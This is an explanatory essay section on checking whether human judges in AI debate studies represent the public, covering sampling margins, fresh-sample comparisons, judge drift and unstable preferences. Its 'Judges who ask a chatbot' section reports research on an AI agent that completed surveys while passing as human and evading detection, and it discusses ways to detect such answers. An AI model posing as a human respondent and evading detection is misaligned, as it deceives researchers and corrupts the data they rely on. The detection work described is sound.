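| People in the group | Margin for one group | Margin for the difference between two such groups |
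|---|---|---|
| 12 | 28 | 40 |
| 68 | 12 | 17 |
| 400 | 5 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 4 |

If the 68 judges in the COVID-19 experiment had split evenly on a question, the population they came from could have been anywhere from 38% to 62% in favour. This range accounts only for chance, not for bias in who volunteered. A pool of 100,000 enthusiasts would have a tiny margin of error, but its estimate of the population's view would still be wrong.

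The original survey is an imperfect standard too, since almost half of the Swiss sample never gave an interview. The European Social Survey also interviews people face to face, and they may admit to different opinions on a website. A bigger limitation is that survey questions are general. Two people can both say that fairness matters a lot to them and still disagree about reporting the student who cheated. A match with the survey is therefore only moderately reassuring, though a mismatch is a good reason to worry about a pool of judges.

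No debate experiment appears to have compared its judges with respondents to a general survey of values. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* surveyed candidate judges about COVID-19, but only to balance its two groups of judges.

### Having other people judge the same debates

All of these checks rely on something other than a verdict. To test the verdicts themselves, the developer has to find out what the public would have decided after the same debates. She could do it in four steps:

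1. Pick about 50 debates at random from those the pool has judged, covering each kind of question.
2. Draw a fresh random sample from the target population, with no skill filter.
3. Give the new judges the same transcripts and instructions, without showing them the earlier verdicts.
4. For each debate, compare how the two groups split, and count how often their majorities differ.

In the earlier invented example, a reading test cut support for answer A from 59.5% among the public to 49% among the judges. The developer would probably miss this 10.5-point gap with 68 people in each group, where the margin is 17 points, but would probably find it with 400 in each, where the margin is seven. Having 400 new people judge each of 50 debates takes 20,000 verdicts, or $66,000 at the $3.30 per verdict estimated earlier. That is small compared with the cost of training on human verdicts.

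She should look at the gap in each debate as well as the average, because a pool that is ten points too favourable to mercy in half the debates and ten points too harsh in the rest has an average error of zero. Some difference is inevitable, since even two groups of 400 drawn from the same population would typically differ by about three points on any one debate.

A sample can also look larger than it is when each person gives several verdicts. The COVID-19 experiment collected 448 verdicts after debates, but from only 51 people. If the correlation between two verdicts by the same person is 0.2, those 448 give about as much information as 175 verdicts from separate people. The margin of error on an average is then about seven points instead of five.

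A gap between the groups may arise because their values differ or because the pool is better at judging. Debates with known answers help separate these explanations. If both groups are equally accurate on facts but split differently on the teacher's dilemma, values are the likelier cause. If the new judges are worse on facts, the developer could give half of them the pool's training and see whether the gap on value questions closes.

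Most people will decline to join the fresh sample too, so it is most informative if the developer recruits it differently from the pool, with better pay and repeated invitations, so that the same people aren't missing from both. She can then compare the same verdicts with a judge model's predictions. No published debate experiment seems to have included such a check.

### Separating the arguments from the pool

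Suppose again that 60% of the public would tell the teacher to ignore the cheating, but only 45% of judges say so after a debate. Either the arguments changed the judges' minds, or the judges already differed from the public before the debate.

Asking the judges for their views both before and after the debate largely shows whether the debate changed their minds or the pool was unusual from the start. Suppose 60% of the public agrees with a claim, but only 45% of the judges do after the debate. If 60% of the judges agreed beforehand, they began like the public and then changed their minds, but if only 46% did, the pool was already unusual and the arguments had almost no effect.

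But people also change their answers when someone simply asks again. To measure this, the developer can randomly assign some judges to a control group that answers twice, with the same interval between answers but no debate to read. If the control group goes from 60% to 56%, only 11 of the 15 points are due to the arguments.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* recorded judges' answers before and after, but its comparison group also heard from an AI adviser, so it is unknown how many judges would have changed their answers anyway. Mainstream judges changed their answer in 24% of debates and 38% of consultancies, while sceptics did so in 28% and 35%. After debate, these judges' accuracy rose from 63% to 70%. Random switching is less likely to explain that rise, because it would tend to move accuracy towards 50%.

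Asking judges for their answers beforehand also has a drawback, because people may defend an answer they have already given. The developer can check for this by asking only half the judges beforehand and comparing the two halves' final verdicts.

With answers from both the pool and a fresh sample before and after the debate, she can also see whether a difference between them existed beforehand or arose during the debate. If the groups differ at first but give similar answers afterward, debate has removed the difference. If they differ only afterward, her judges respond to arguments differently from the public, perhaps because of their training or experience.

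### Judges who change with experience

A pool of judges that passes every check at first may fail later, because judges learn from the debates they read and some leave. No study of debate judges appears to have measured this drift, but a developer could measure it by periodically having the pool judge the same set of debates, kept out of training. The set has to stay the same because debaters change during training, so new debates would differ from old ones.

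Suppose that in January, 60% of new judges take the merciful side on half of this set. In June, 48% of the judges who have stayed take the merciful side on the other half, which is similar, compared with 59% of newcomers recruited in the same way. The experienced judges' verdicts have therefore shifted, while the public's views have hardly changed.

She then has to look up how the people who stayed voted in January. If 60% of them were merciful then, experience has probably changed them, and she could limit how long people serve on value questions. If only 48% were, they haven't changed and merciful judges have left, so she needs to find out why.

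### Judges who ask a chatbot

Paid participants can also hand the work to an AI system. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that completed surveys by itself, gave coherent and plausible answers, and evaded detection. Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume a coherent response comes from a person.

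Judges' reliance on a chatbot would be especially damaging when they are chosen to represent the public, because a chatbot's errors don't cancel out. If 60% of the public favours answer A and the chatbot always picks B, A loses its majority once a sixth of the judges rely on the chatbot. The pool would still match the census if those judges had described themselves truthfully.

Westwood showed that such answers are possible, but not that they are common. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that he and two later papers overstate the case and conflate different risks. One of these critics works for Prolific, another used to advise it, and the journal they submitted the reply to rejected it, but the distinction they draw between the risks is fair.

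There is still little evidence about how often survey participants use AI to write their answers. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) flagged anyone who both copied text out of a survey and pasted in text from elsewhere. This caught 8% of participants in a basic five-minute survey on Prolific, which was probably about four people, since the study's 150 participants were spread over three versions. The method can wrongly flag honest people, and it misses anyone who uses an assistant built into their browser. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers reported seeing AI-generated ones. The other 56 may have prevented the problem or failed to notice it.

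*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a more encouraging study by Çelebi, Exley and colleagues, in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed an attention check based on a video, while AI agents passed it in only 17% of 240 runs. If 5% of submissions came from such agents, the check would reduce their share to about 1%. But newer agents may do better, and the check can't stop a person who watches the video and then pastes the debate into a chatbot.

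AI use can be harder to detect among debate judges than among survey respondents, because the researchers who noticed AI answers relied mostly on the style of the writing, and a verdict may be a single click. Asking for written reasons would give the developer something to examine. She could also have a random group of judges decide some of the debates on a supervised video call. If the unsupervised judges' verdicts differ from this group's and are closer to a popular chatbot's, some of the unsupervised judges are probably using AI. This comparison works even when nobody can identify which judges used it.

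### Verdicts without a stable preference

An honest judge may also give a verdict without having a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that this is common in human feedback for AI. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse's finding that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart.

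The researchers looked for people in existing datasets who had rated the same thing more than once. In PRISM, one participant scored the same exchange, in which the chatbot answered "Hello" with an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100, though it is hard to have a view about a greeting. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

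They also used PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a request to an AI system is. When two requests meant the same thing but used different words, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to an equivalent request worded differently. The analysis covered only three such pairs, so the exact percentage may not apply elsewhere.

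The repeat test suggested earlier for finding careless judges, in which they see the same debate twice, is useful here too. It distinguishes two situations that look identical in a single vote. Suppose 60% of judges favour A:

- If 60% of them firmly favour A and 40% firmly favour B, nearly everyone will repeat her verdict.
- If every judge is undecided and picks A with a probability of 60%, only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% will repeat theirs.

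In the first case the public is divided and someone has to decide how to treat the minority, while in the second there is no minority, only people who find the choice difficult. An "I can't decide" option would help identify people in the second group. Ghafouri and colleagues report that survey answers shift dramatically when researchers add a "don't know" option.

Dropping judges who contradict themselves is another skill filter and can change the result. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's view of whether a request was harmful in 18.6% of cases. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency. A simpler explanation for part of it may be that someone who rates everything at 100 can never contradict herself. Ghafouri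 and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters produces a better model.

It seems better for a representative panel to keep undecided judges and record them as undecided, because much of the public is undecided too. The developer could give less weight to debates that few people judge consistently.

Asking judges the same question again won't reveal whether they are answering the question the developer intended. Asked who won a debate, one judge may choose the better speaker, another the answer she thinks is true, and a third the answer she would like the system to give. All three could give the same verdict each time they are asked. The developer would have to interview some judges about how they decided and then clarify the instructions.

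### What to publish

Outsiders can repeat most of these checks if a study or developer publishes enough about its judges. Individual records can identify people from small groups, so some of the details may have to go to independent researchers under a confidentiality agreement. The rest could be public:

- **Population:** whom the judges are meant to represent, and why.
- **Recruitment:** where the judges came from, their pay, the languages they could use, and how many people in each group were invited, replied, passed, served and left.
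- **Filters:** every test or rule that excluded people, with the traits and values of those who failed.
- **Traits:** the judges' traits beside census figures, including traits without quotas, with absolute and comparative disparities and z-scores.
- **Response:** the R-indicator, the coefficient of variation, and the traits used to calculate them.
- **Values:** the survey questions, the judges' answers and the public's answers, with margins of error.
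- **Sample size:** the number of judges as well as verdicts, the most verdicts by any one judge, and the effective sample size after weighting.
- **Verdicts:** each judge's verdict on each debate, before and after the arguments, and the rule for combining them.
- **Controls:** how far answers changed among people who read no debate.
- **Fresh sample:** how the public split on the same debates, and how often its majority differed from the pool's.
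- **Stability:** how often judges repeated their verdicts, how many were undecided, and how experienced judges compared with newcomers.
- **AI use:** what the judges were told about chatbots, how many were flagged, and the results with and without them.
- **Judge model:** the share of verdicts that came from a model, and how well it predicted the fresh sample's split on debates it hadn't seen.
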